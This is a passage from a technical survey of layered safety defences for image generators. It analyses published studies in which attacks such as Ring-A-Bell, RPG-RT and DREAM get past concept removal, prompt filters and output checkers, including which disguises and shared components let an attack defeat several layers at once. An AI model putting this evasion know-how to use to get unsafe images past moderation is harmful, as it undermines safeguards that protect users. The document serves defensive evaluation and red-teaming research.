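| Hosted service | Stays on, but judges only the text | Stays on and judges what the user would receive | Stays on, and the operator can adjust it at any time | Stays in place, since users can't reach the weights |
| Hosted service with customer fine-tuning | Stays on | Stays on and still judges the new model's pictures | Stays on, but needs testing on each new model | Can weaken even if the training pictures are harmless |
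| Downloadable weights | Users can delete it | Users can delete it | Users can delete it | Travels with the file, but skilled users can recover the concept and fine-tuning can restore it |
| Image editing | Ignores the uploaded picture | Can inspect the upload and the result | Can steer the edit, but the upload may already contain the concept | May fail if the upload supplies the concept |
| Newly banned concept | Operator adds a word or concept | Operator adds a description or retrains a classifier, then checks for false alarms | Operator adds a description, with immediate effect | Takes seconds to hours plus testing, and misses copies already downloaded |

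## Putting a checker behind a model with a concept removed

The clearest measurements of an output checker and concept removal working together come from Hsu and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They attacked seven removal settings twice, once without Stable Diffusion's own checker and once with it. The models and methods date from 2022 and 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but comparing the two sets of results can still show what each layer was doing.

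### The Ring-A-Bell experiment

Hsu and colleagues started from 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from I2P. The violence set excluded prompts that mostly produced nudity, so the two sets would not overlap. They generated one image per prompt with a fixed seed, and used NudeNet to judge nudity and Q16 to judge violence.

Their attack, Ring-A-Bell, rewrites prompts using a public text encoder and needs no access to the model under attack.

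The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The "any of three" columns give the union figures, which count a prompt as a success if any of its three versions succeeds.

| Model | Nudity, no checker | Nudity, checker | Nudity, checker, any of three | Violence, no checker | Violence, checker | Violence, checker, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 93.7% | 30.5% | 49.5% | 96.4% | 82.8% | 99.2% |
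| ESD | 35.8% | 9.5% | 22.1% | 54.0% | 49.2% | 84.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, max | 42.1% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 38.4% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 61.1% | 12.6% | 32.6% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 76.4% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 91.6% | 35.8% | 57.9% | 76.4% | 68.4% | 95.6% |
| Negative prompt | 34.7% | 8.4% | 16.8% | 80.0% | 68.0% | 90.8% |
| Concept Ablation | 89.5% | 37.9% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 85.2% | 98.8% |
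| Forget-Me-Not | 68.4% | 28.4% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 74.4% | 98.8% |

For nudity, the checker reduced attackers' success rate by more than half behind every model. The rate was 9.5% with ESD and the checker together, far lower than with either alone. An attacker with three versions of each prompt still succeeded 22.1% of the time. For violence, the checker made little difference.

Under attack, the checker let through more nudity when combined with Concept Ablation or the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion than when used alone on the unprotected model.

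### Separating the two layers

Let $u$ be the share of a model's images that are unsafe, and let $m$ be the conditional miss rate, the share of those unsafe images that the checker fails to block. Of $N$ images, $uN$ are unsafe, and $m \times uN$ of these reach the user. Dividing by $N$ gives the share of all images that are both unsafe and delivered:

$$d = u \times m$$

This follows from the definitions and assumes nothing about how the layers interact. Given measurements of $u$ and $d$, the miss rate is $m = d/u$. For nudity under attack, the checker missed $30.5/93.7$, or about 33%, of the unsafe images from the unprotected model and $9.5/35.8$, or about 27%, of those from ESD. For violence, it missed $49.2/54.0$, or 91%, of the unsafe images from ESD.

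The miss rate depends on both the checker and the model. Every test used the same checker, but each model produced different unsafe images for it to classify.

This calculation doesn't work for the "any of three" figures, because they count prompts instead of images. At least one of the three versions succeeded against ESD for 55.8% of the nudity prompts without the checker and 22.1% with it, so about 40% of the prompts that succeeded without the checker still succeeded with it. This is higher than the 26% miss rate because a prompt can produce up to three unsafe images, and it still counts as a success if the checker misses any one of them.

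Each nudity percentage corresponds to a whole number of images out of 95. The next table gives these numbers for the unaltered I2P prompts and the single-version attack.

| Model | Unaltered prompts: unsafe | Delivered | Missed | Attack: unsafe | Delivered | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 50 | 7 | 14% | 89 | 29 | 33% |
| ESD | 12 | 5 | 42% | 34 | 9 | 26% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, max | 2 | 2 | 100% | 40 | 7 | 18% |
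| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 12 | 6 | 50% | 58 | 12 | 21% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 29 | 3 | 10% | 87 | 34 | 39% |
| Negative prompt | 4 | 2 | 50% | 33 | 8 | 24% |
| Concept Ablation | 56 | 9 | 16% | 85 | 36 | 42% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 36 | 15 | 42% | 65 | 27 | 42% |

Forget-Me-Not reduced the number of unsafe images on the unaltered prompts from 50 to 36. But the checker missed 15 of those 36, compared with 7 of the unprotected model's 50, so users would have received about twice as many unsafe images as with the checker alone. When a checker screens the output, removal helps only if it lowers $u$ by a larger factor than it raises $m$.

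The formula also separates the attack's effects on the two layers. With no concept removed, the attack raised the number of unsafe images delivered roughly fourfold, from 7 to 29. The model produced 1.8 times as many unsafe images, and the checker's miss rate was 2.3 times as high. The attack therefore weakened the checker too, even though nobody had tuned the attack against it. This may be because the rewritten prompts led to stranger pictures, which CLIP places further from the stored concepts.

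The attack nearly tripled the number of unsafe images that ESD generated, but the checker missed a smaller share of them, so the number delivered rose only from 5 to 9.

### Do the layers miss the same images?

If the two layers failed independently, the checker would miss the same share of unsafe images behind ESD as behind the unprotected model. The expected share of unsafe images delivered under attack would be

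$$0.358 \times 0.326 \approx 11.7\%$$

The measured share was 9.5%, or 9 images instead of the expected 11. If the layers were independent, 9 or fewer would occur about 29% of the time, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that the combination works better than independent layers would.

(Multiplying the two success rates, 35.8% for ESD alone and 30.5% for the checker alone, gives 10.9%, which is too low. The 30.5% is not a miss rate, because it already includes the unprotected model's unsafe rate. The mistake matters more when that rate is lower. On the unaltered prompts, it would give an expected 0.9% instead of the correct 1.8%.)

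The unaltered prompts show the opposite pattern. The checker missed 14% of the unprotected model's images with nudity. If the two layers worked independently, it would have missed about 2 of ESD's 12 unsafe images, but it missed 5. Across both models, it missed 12 of 62 unsafe images. If those misses were spread at random, ESD's 12 images would include 5 or more of them only about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence, because comparing seven removal settings gives seven chances for such a coincidence.

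But the other strong removal settings show the same pattern. ESD, the negative prompt and the two stronger settings of Safe Latent Diffusion together produced 30 unsafe images on these prompts, and the checker missed 15. They all used the same 95 prompts, though, so a few prompts could account for many of the misses.

Removal probably eliminates the most blatant nudity first and leaves borderline pictures, which are also hard for the checker. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, provide some evidence that removal makes pictures milder. They gave newer models 1,000 explicit prompts and recorded how often NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion checker each flagged the results. On FLUX.1-dev, ESD reduced the share of images that NudeNet flagged from 25.6% to 5.7%, but the share that the checker flagged fell only from 61.1% to 32.5%. So after removal, at least 26.8% of all images triggered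 the checker even though NudeNet found no explicit nudity in them. Many of these were presumably suggestive pictures without exposed body parts.

That result doesn't settle what happened in the Ring-A-Bell experiment, because there the checker flagged more images than NudeNet. Ziv and Sharif also don't report how many images both tools flagged, so we can't calculate a miss rate. Their results do show a drawback of combining the layers. If NudeNet was right, at least 82% of the images the checker would have blocked behind ESD contained no explicit nudity, compared with at least 58% before removal. As with any checker, precision falls as unsafe images become rarer.

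Some of the checker's apparent misses may be NudeNet's mistakes. On the AI-generated sexual images in *UnsafeBench*, the checker had an F1 of 0.73 and NudeNet 0.60, so NudeNet may have been less accurate than the checker it was used to evaluate. When NudeNet wrongly flags a harmless image and the checker correctly passes it, the checker is counted as missing an unsafe image. These errors matter more when the removal works better, because fewer images are truly unsafe and more are harmless ones that NudeNet could wrongly flag.

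The data put a rough limit on this effect. NudeNet flagged only 2 of the 95 images from Safe Latent Diffusion's max setting, so it wrongly flagged at most about 2% of them. If it made mistakes at that rate on ESD's images, about 2 of the 12 flagged images were harmless. Even if the checker had passed both harmless images, it would still have missed 3 of the 10 unsafe ones. Errors of this size by NudeNet would narrow the gap with the unprotected model but not close it.

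NudeNet can also miss nudity. *UnsafeBench* found that both NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion checker often missed artistic depictions of it. An image that both miss counts as safe in both runs of the experiment, so it lowers the measured unsafe rate, and the checker's failure isn't counted.

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors' results with the labels that three experts gave to each of about 8,000 generated images. It attributes disagreements between people and detectors to differences in tolerance, abstract or artistic content, and poor image quality. Removing a concept can change the images' content and quality, though not tolerance, so a detector's error rate on the original model's images may not hold for the edited model.

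Under attack, the pattern for the four strong settings reversed. The checker missed 36 of their 165 unsafe images, or 22%, compared with 33% for the unprotected model. Perhaps an attack forceful enough to overcome strong removal tends to produce blatant nudity, which the checker recognises. But this doesn't explain why the checker missed 41% of the unsafe images from the three weaker settings. The samples are too small to choose between explanations, so an operator should measure the miss rate for the model in use.

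### Why violence got through

For violence, the checker missed between 85% and 94% of the unsafe images behind every model, with or without the attack, because all of its stored concepts are sexual, as Rando and colleagues found. It blocked 12 of the 135 violent images that ESD produced under attack. Those 12 may also have contained nudity, since the selection rule allowed prompts that produced nudity up to half the time, or they may have been false alarms for sexual content.

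Nearly all the protection therefore came from concept removal, and its results varied widely between methods. Under attack and without the checker, the max setting of Safe Latent Diffusion produced violence for 19% of the prompts, ESD for 54% and the negative prompt for 80%. The negative prompt had been the strongest method against nudity in the same test.

Q16's false alarms probably inflate both the unsafe rates and the miss rates, but correcting for them couldn't make the checker a good safeguard against violence.

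The contrast is specific to this checker. If Espresso's reported 20% miss rate for violent images also held behind ESD, the combination would let violent images through about 11% of the time ($0.54 \times 0.20$) instead of 49%. This is a rough projection, because the miss rate can change with the model and the attack. Still, replacing a checker that doesn't cover the category should help much more than small improvements to the removal method.

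### Newer removal methods

The unsafe rate $u$ has fallen a long way since the Ring-A-Bell experiment, at least on published prompts. Zheng and colleagues used Ring-A-Bell prompts for sexual content to compare newer methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a checker:

| Method | Unsafe images on Ring-A-Bell prompts |
|---|---|
| No removal | 59% |
| ESD | 51% |
| UCE | 14% |
| MACE | 10% |
| RECE | 6% |
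| AdvUnlearn | 6% |
| TRCE | 1% |
| OPSD-Erase | 0% |

Their own method, OPSD-Erase, lets the edited model generate images during training and corrects each denoising step, so the model learns from the kind of half-finished images it will produce in use. On Z-Image, a newer generator that uses flow matching, OPSD-Erase reduced the share of unsafe images from 42% to 1%.

The percentages are consistent with a set of 79 prompts, so even where the result is zero, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. ESD reduced the unsafe rate only from 35% to 31% even on ordinary user prompts, which suggests that this version was weaker than the one Hsu and colleagues tested. More importantly, nobody tuned these prompts against the newer methods.

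Since $d$ can never exceed $u$, a checker has little left to catch when $u$ is truly near zero. It is then mainly a backup, in case a prompt outside the test set still produces an unsafe image. A test in which the model produces no unsafe images can't measure how well the checker works, because the checker has nothing to catch or miss.

A model can also have a low unsafe rate because it has stopped drawing recognisable pictures. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests on Z-Image, a version of ESD reduced the share of unsafe images across all seven I2P categories from 12.2% to 1.3%, but the model's score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, fell from 61 to 14. OPSD-Erase left 4.1% of the images unsafe and scored 55.

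Such damage can go unnoticed when researchers measure quality only on harmless prompts. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a model may draw harmless prompts well but produce unrecognisable images for sensitive ones, and detectors then count those images as safe. It recommends using the same sensitive prompts to measure both safety and how well the images match the prompts. It also warns that NudeNet can wrongly label swimwear and sports clothing unsafe. To avoid this, it uses a vision-language model with four ratings, which separate partial exposure from more serious content.

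Companies often release faster versions of their models that need only one to four denoising steps, and Ziv and Sharif found concept removal less effective on these. ESD left explicit nudity in 8.2% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but in 15.0% from its fast version, Turbo. Their own removal method for fast models, DICE, reduced the rate to 4.6% on another fast model, FLUX Schnell, while the earlier methods they tested left at least 16.1%. An operator who switches to a faster version should therefore measure both $u$ and $m$ again.

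### What each layer adds

The table shows how many unsafe images would reach users with ESD alone, with the checker alone, and with both.

| Test | No safeguard | Checker only | ESD only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, unaltered prompts (95) | 50 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Nudity, attack (95) | 89 | 29 | 34 | 9 |
| Violence, unaltered prompts (250) | 151 | 142 | 106 | 98 |
| Violence, attack (250) | 241 | 207 | 135 | 123 |

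On unaltered nudity prompts, the checker accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe images, and adding ESD stopped only 2 more. Under attack, adding ESD to the checker stopped 20 more. An operator who tested only unaltered prompts might decide that ESD wasn't worth adding, and would lose most of the protection against this attack. For violence, ESD accounted for most of the reduction, but the combination still delivered an unsafe image for about half of the attacked prompts.

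Researchers who publish results for a removal method must also state whether a checker was running. Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes with its checker, so a researcher who forgets to switch it off may attribute the checker's effect to the removal method. The next table shows how much results for the same two methods can vary on the 95 unaltered nudity prompts.

| Checker setting | Change with ESD | Change with Forget-Me-Not |
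|---|---|---|
| Off for both models | 50 → 12, down 76% | 50 → 36, down 28% |
| On for both models | 7 → 5, down 29% | 7 → 15, up 114% |
| Off for the original model, on for the edited one | 50 → 5, down 90% | 50 → 15, down 70% |

The first row measures the removal method itself, and the second measures what the method adds to a service that already has this checker. The third mixes the two and makes Forget-Me-Not look effective, although the method made the service worse on these prompts.

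*Attention Shift* (2024), a paper on steering models away from unsafe content, states that its baseline is Stable Diffusion with the safety filter disabled. Readers also need to know whether the filter was disabled in the protected model. They can't tell from the label "concept erasure", because Chen and colleagues include the built-in checker in one of their categories of concept erasure, "post-hoc correction", alongside negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion.

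The best practice is to report $u$ and $d$ for the same images, so that readers can calculate the miss rate. This takes little extra work, since the checker can run on images the researchers have already generated.

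## When the attacker adapts to the whole system

Hsu and colleagues prepared their attack without using any responses from the systems they tested. Someone attacking a hosted service can learn something about its safeguards from the picture or refusal it returns for each request. A test that uses prompts prepared in advance does not account for this feedback.

### Why a fixed list overstates safety

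A list of attack prompts contains prompts that worked against an earlier model. When Choi and colleagues tested the MMA-Diffusion prompts on the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, 95% of the images contained nudity. *InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, reports pornographic images for only 1% to 26% of MMA-Diffusion prompts on five newer open models.

The newer models are less safe than the old attack prompts suggest. The same paper also tested prompts that a vision-language model wrote by describing real images, without tuning them against any generator. These descriptions produced pornographic images 31% to 77% of the time. On FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, the rate was 1.2% for the old attack prompts and 30.5% for the descriptions. Some old attack prompts do remain effective, with those from Ring-A-Bell still working 45% to 60% of the time.

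The choice of list of attack prompts can also reverse the ranking of two safeguards. In *DiSCO*, Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026) ran published attack prompts against several removal methods. With Ring-A-Bell prompts, RECE let through 3.2% and ESD 23.2%. But with MMA-Diffusion prompts, RECE let through 32.0% and ESD 6.2%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, tested a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter cut the success rate of the MMA-Diffusion attack, whose prompts often contain garbled text, from 91% to zero. But two attacks that use fluent sentences still succeeded about 90% of the time, almost as often as without the filter.

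Layered systems have a further problem, because a prompt that defeats one layer may do badly against the next. Let $u(p)$ and $m(p)$ be the unsafe rate and the miss rate for a single prompt $p$. Here are three prompts with invented numbers:

| Prompt tuned against | Unsafe images, $u$ | Missed by the checker, $m$ | Delivered, $u \times m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removal only | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| The checker only | 10% | 80% | 8% |
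| Both together | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A tester with only the first two prompts would report that at most 8% get through. An attacker who learns from the whole system looks for the third. In general,

$$\max_p\, u(p)\,m(p) \;\le\; \max_p u(p) \times \max_p m(p)$$

If these three prompts were the only ones possible, the right-hand side would be $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$. So attacking each layer separately can give an upper limit, a fixed list gives a lower limit, and the two can be far apart. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) accordingly recommends that evaluators search for failures adaptively and state what kind of attacker they assume.

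### RPG-RT against single safeguards

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reports the broadest test of this kind. It covers nineteen systems, two of which combined several safeguards. The attack, RPG-RT, learns from the system's responses and needs no access to the model or knowledge of its safeguards.

The nudity test used 95 prompts from I2P, chosen by the same rule as in the Ring-A-Bell experiment. Each prompt was used to generate 30 images with different seeds, and the success rate is the share of these images in which NudeNet found nudity. The table compares RPG-RT with the best result from five earlier attacks, one of which was tested in two versions.

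| Safeguard | Best earlier attack | RPG-RT |
|---|---|---|
| GuardT2I (prompt filter) | 25.69% | 32.49% |
| Text classifier (prompt filter) | 43.12% | 63.19% |
| Word list (prompt filter) | 34.56% | 80.98% |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in checker | 14.91% | 43.16% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.93% | 40.35% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, max | 44.88% | 41.15% |
| ESD | 32.14% | 62.91% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 72.46% | 76.95% |
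| Negative prompt | 22.04% | 82.98% |

A negative prompt looked like a better defense than Safe Latent Diffusion's max setting under the earlier attacks, but it let through twice as much under RPG-RT. AdvUnlearn also looked almost unbreakable until it faced RPG-RT, which learns from the system's responses. AdvUnlearn is trained against a simulated attacker, but that attacker probably never found the kind of prompt that RPG-RT found.

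Some of the earlier attacks also tune their prompts to the target instead of using a fixed list, and three of the six versions can access the model's internals, which RPG-RT cannot. More access to the model therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

Attacks can succeed more often than RPG-RT did. Ring-A-Bell did slightly better against the max setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. RPG-RT also tries to keep the picture close to the original request. When Cao and colleagues relaxed that requirement, its success rate against the built-in checker rose from 43% to 78%, so an attacker who will accept any explicit picture is harder to stop than one who wants a particular picture.

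The results may be inflated because NudeNet seems to have both guided the attack and measured its success. RPG-RT could therefore have learned to produce pictures that NudeNet wrongly flags. Human labels on a sample would have shown how often that happened.

Attackers can also retry a prompt, which makes them more likely to succeed than the rates per image suggest. Against the built-in checker, all 95 prompts succeeded at least once in 30 tries, after 2.6 tries on average. AdvUnlearn did no better, with an average of 2.7 tries. GuardT2I took the most tries to get past, 6.6 on average, and about 9% of the prompts never succeeded against it.

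The attack took about 9,000 requests to learn, which the operator of a hosted service might notice. But it can then be used on new prompts without further learning. On 94 I2P prompts not used in learning, it succeeded 38% of the time against the checker and 70% against the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion.

Cao and colleagues tested GuardT2I and the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion on four other categories, and which safeguard worked better depended on the category. GuardT2I let through less violence (47% against 62%), while Safe Latent Diffusion let through far fewer pictures of specific politicians (11% against 41%). The results for the discrimination category mean little, because the test counted faces with darker skin as unsafe.

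### RPG-RT against several safeguards at once

Cao and colleagues combined the built-in checker with the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, then added the text classifier.

| Attack | Checker alone | Safe Latent Diffusion alone | Both | Both plus text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 14.39% | 20.60% | 14.56% | 4.78% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 3.01% | 72.46% | 2.11% | 0.00% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 14.91% | 24.49% | 10.33% | 1.33% |
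| FLIRT | 14.91% | 41.93% | 12.78% | 5.67% |
| RPG-RT | 43.16% | 76.95% | 34.17% | 13.89% |

How much a second layer helps depends on the attack. Against SneakyPrompt, the checker alone let through 14.39%, and the checker and concept removal together let through 14.56%, so removal added nothing. Against Ring-A-Bell, the checker provided nearly all the protection. Against RPG-RT, the combination let through about a fifth less than the checker alone and less than half as much as Safe Latent Diffusion alone.

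But the combined tests almost certainly used different prompts from the tests of single systems, though the paper's appendix doesn't specify which. Ring-A-Bell generates the same prompts whatever the target, yet their average perplexity is 7,307 in the separate tests of the checker and Safe Latent Diffusion and 5,947 in the combined tests. Also, all but one of the combined percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of images out of 900. Using 30 prompts with 30 images each would give that total, whereas 95 prompts would give 2,850.

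That makes the benefit of the second layer uncertain. If we assume that success rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error is about 4.6 points for an average over 30 prompts and 2.6 points for an average over 95. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{4.6^2 + 2.6^2} \approx 5.3$ points, so the fall from 43.16% to 34.17% is only about 1.7 standard errors. The difference of 0.17 points for SneakyPrompt is far too small to show that removal made anything worse.

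The text classifier's effect is easier to trust, since both combined systems seem to have faced the same prompts. On its own the classifier was weak, and RPG-RT succeeded against it 63% of the time. Adding it to the other two safeguards cut the success rate by more than half, from 34.17% to 13.89%, though about one attempt in seven still produced an unsafe image. The study doesn't report how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

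(Multiplying the two single-layer rates gives about 33%, close to the measured 34%, but this doesn't show that the layers fail independently. The checker's 43% is not a miss rate, and RPG-RT learned different prompts for each system.)

Cao and colleagues also tested an attack trained on one system against another, and the results help explain why combining safeguards can work. After training on the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, RPG-RT succeeded against the checker only 4.00% of the time, compared with 43.16% after training on the checker itself. When it was trained on the checker instead, its success rate against Safe Latent Diffusion fell from 76.95% to 23.82%. Overcoming removal tends to take a strong push towards explicit content, which the checker detects best, so the two safeguards push the attacker in opposite directions and an attack on both has to compromise.

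### Other measurements of combined safeguards

Li, Wang and colleagues tested two combinations of safeguards against DREAM, an attack that also learns only from the system's responses. They counted a prompt as successful if any of three images got past every safeguard and showed sexual content, according to the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*.

| Safeguards | MMA-Diffusion | FLIRT | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
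| ESD | 35.9% | 17.1% | 72.1% |
| Built-in checker | 40.5% | 26.5% | 64.7% |
| Keyword filter, ESD and built-in checker | 14.4% | 2.3% | 37.3% |
| Text classifier | 1.5% | 8.5% | 62.3% |
| Image classifier | 4.7% | 45.9% | 57.3% |
| Text classifier and image classifier | 0.1% | 7.6% | 52.8% |

Both combinations look strong against FLIRT and much weaker against DREAM. The text and image classifiers together let through only 4.5 points less than the image classifier alone, although they inspect different things. The reduction was larger for the combination that included ESD.

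These rates look worse than those from Cao and colleagues partly because each prompt gets three tries. If 37.3% of prompts succeed at least once in three tries, and the tries for a given prompt are independent, the success rate per image is between about 14% (if all prompts are equally likely to succeed) and 37% (if some always succeed and the rest never do).

In a smaller case study, a keyword filter in front of UCE let through 60.2%, compared with 89.0% for UCE alone. When the researchers gave DREAM advance knowledge of the filter, it learned faster but reached only 63.4%. Keeping a filter's design secret therefore seems to slow an attacker but give little lasting protection.

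The false positive rate of combined safeguards can't exceed the sum of their separate rates, so Li, Wang and colleagues overstate the problem when they warn that false positives increase "exponentially" as an operator adds safeguards. Even so, three filters that each block 5% of harmless requests could together block about 14%, and an operator willing to accept that rate may do better with a stricter threshold on one good checker. When the researchers used the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier as the only safeguard and judged the images by hand, DREAM succeeded with 43.3% of prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and with 16.7% at a rate of 5%. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only about 30 prompts.

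Another attack study, *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025), put a text classifier in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the built-in safety checker on its output. The attack succeeded for 13.5% of prompts with one image per prompt and 29.5% with four. Switching to a different text classifier, Detoxify, with the same model and checker raised the rates to 22.0% and 52.5%.

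Zhang and colleagues' own defence, DiSCO, is meant to be added to whatever safeguards a system already has. When a detector flags an image, DiSCO adds words to the prompt and generates again. To choose the words, it uses 25 safe and 25 unsafe images from the same system, labelled by people, and prefers additions that give a high value of

$$J = (1-\lambda)\,\overline{\cos}(v, \text{safe}) - \lambda\,\overline{\cos}(v, \text{unsafe})$$

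Here $v$ is the CLIP vector of the new image, the bars denote averages over a sample of the labelled images, and $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. The search takes 180 quick trial images per flagged request.

| Removal method | Alone | With DiSCO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, max | 40.7% | 23.0% |
| SAFREE | 28.3% | 12.6% |
| RECE | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| ESD | 11.7% | 4.8% |

These are averages over four sets of published attack prompts. SAFREE adjusts the encoded prompt to move it away from unsafe concepts. NudeNet both triggers DiSCO and scores the result, so the improvement is less meaningful than it looks. A service that blocked every image NudeNet flagged would score 0% on this test. DiSCO's advantage over blocking is that some users receive a safe picture instead of a refusal.

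A further test suggests that much of DiSCO's effect comes from disturbing the attack. On 340 prompts that had all produced unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding random words cut the unsafe share to 73%, and DiSCO cut it to 63%. Published attack prompts are evidently fragile, and an attacker who could see DiSCO's results would probably look for sturdier ones.

Two removal methods can also work together. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) combined an edit to the text encoder with concept removal in the denoiser and reduced the attack success rate on FLUX.1-dev to 12.63%.

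The best results for a current layered system come from *InGuard*. Its first layer classifies the encoded prompt, the second adjusts the encoding of risky prompts, and the third inspects an estimate of the final image partway through denoising. On five recent open models, 97.9% to 98.8% of results were safe, and when the third layer stopped a request, it saved at least half of the denoising steps. But the test prompts were fixed and came from the same process as the first layer's training prompts, so these figures are better evidence about ordinary misuse than about an attacker who adapts to the system.

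Some studies tested attacks on commercial services, whose layers outsiders can't separate. In a test of only ten prompts, RPG-RT succeeded 31.33% of the time against OpenAI's DALL·E 3, while three earlier attacks each succeeded less than 5% of the time. Li, Wang and colleagues measured a 32.3% success rate for sexual and violent content, with people judging the images. *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (2025) reports 37.6% on a measure that allows four images per prompt. DALL·E 3 dates from 2023, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

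### When layers fail together

Two safeguards with low miss rates can still make a poor combination. Suppose that 8% of unsafe images are disguised in a way that defeats both of two checkers, and that each checker independently misses 2% of the rest. Each checker then misses about 10% of unsafe images. Together they miss $0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.02^2$, or about 8%, rather than the 1% they would miss if all their misses were independent. An attacker who finds the disguise can use it to get every unsafe image past both checkers.

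Concept removal and the checker can fail together if they share a component. *TokenProber* (2025) describes how the prompt encoder and built-in checker in Stable Diffusion 1.4 both rely on CLIP. Guidance-based removal relies on it too. An unusual depiction that CLIP doesn't associate with nudity may therefore get past both the removal and the checker. CLIP is also public, so attackers can study it without sending the service any requests.

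Layers can depend on each other in less obvious ways. In *InGuard*, the second layer acts only on prompts that the first has classified as risky, so if the first misses a risky prompt, the second does not act on it either. The third layer is there partly to catch such cases, and it has a fair chance of doing so because it examines the developing image instead of the text.

A shared definition is harder to fix, because replacing the software doesn't help. If an operator uses one list of forbidden concepts for the prompt filter, the removal and the checker, anything missing from the list passes all three. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) tests moderation tools and nine removal methods on about 5,800 prompts whose concepts are safe separately but unsafe together. A list of single concepts has no entry for such a combination, however many layers use the list.

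A single disguise can also get past safeguards that share neither software nor a list. Artistic depictions of nudity are a likely example, since both NudeNet and the built-in checker often miss them. A removal method that learned from photographs might miss them too.

### When layers fail apart

Safeguards are more likely to catch what the others miss if they inspect different things. A prompt filter can catch a request that would produce an unsafe picture the checker misses, and the checker can catch an unsafe picture from an innocent prompt. This may be why a weak text classifier helped so much in the tests by Cao and colleagues. However, combining text and image classifiers gave only a small gain against DREAM, so inspecting different inputs doesn't always help much.

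Different training also matters, and removal methods with different names may still have much in common. Li, Wang and colleagues trained DREAM on a model protected by Concept Ablation, then used it against other defenses without further training. It kept 80% to 87% of its full success rate against ESD, UCE and RECE, but only 63% against the built-in checker. An operator who already uses one of these removal methods would therefore probably gain more from adding a checker than from adding a second removal method of the same kind.

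Finally, two safeguards may cover different categories. The built-in checker looks only for sexual content, so an operator might add a removal method for violence. The pair covers more than either does alone, but each category still has only one safeguard, so an attacker who wants violent pictures only has to defeat the removal method.

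## Testing a layered defence

A test of a layered system has to measure how often someone can get an unsafe image out of it and how much the safeguards worsen the system for everyone else. Both results depend heavily on decisions the tester makes before generating any images, so the order of the steps matters.

### Fix the policy first

The tester starts by listing the categories to cover and writing down what counts as unsafe in each. Anyone who leaves this until the images are in can choose the result. *ScaleErasure* (2026) breaks down what NudeNet detected in images from the I2P prompts, using a generator that builds images autoregressively:

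| Method | Armpits and bellies | Female breasts | Genitalia and anuses | All exposed body parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 680 | 283 | 3 | 1,042 |
| UCE | 266 | 303 | 23 | 646 |
| ESD-u | 196 | 76 | 3 | 296 |

UCE reduced total nudity detections by 38%, but most of the original detections were armpits and bellies, and the count for female breasts, genitalia and anuses rose from 286 to 326. Some researchers use a broad definition of nudity. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), for example, includes exposed armpits, bellies and feet.

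The policy should also name the detector's version and its confidence threshold. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses two versions of NudeNet, two lists of body parts and thresholds of 0.45 and 0.6 to match the rules of earlier benchmarks. Its results can therefore be compared fairly within each table, but not across tables.

### Measure each layer, then the whole system

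The next step is to test four setups on the same prompts: the unprotected model, the model with the concept removed, the unprotected model with the checker, and the model with both safeguards. This takes only two rounds of image generation, since the checker can run on saved images. Testing a prompt filter requires no images. The test of both safeguards should still go through the live service, to catch a checker that someone forgot to switch on.

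A test of a layered defence needs results from the unprotected model, because prompts that rarely produce unsafe images even without protection make the defence look stronger than it is. It also needs results for each layer alone, to show how much each contributes and whether one makes the other less effective.

A tester who chose prompts because they had worked before also needs to rerun them on the unprotected model with fresh random seeds. In *Six-CD*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept only harm prompts that had produced flagged images in at least four of five tries, so the average success rate in that round was at least 80%. When they ran the selected prompts on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate was 77%, probably because some prompts had been selected by luck. A tester who used the selection round as the baseline would wrongly attribute that drop to the safeguard.

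### Report every category separately

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on 14 categories of risky content. An operator who saw only the average results would miss large differences between models in individual categories. On average, 79% of the prompts worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 77% on PixArt-alpha. But explicit pornography prompts worked 98% of the time on Stable Diffusion and 21% on PixArt-alpha, while prompts for bloody images worked 68% and 91% of the time, respectively.

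### Use ordinary, borderline and adversarial prompts

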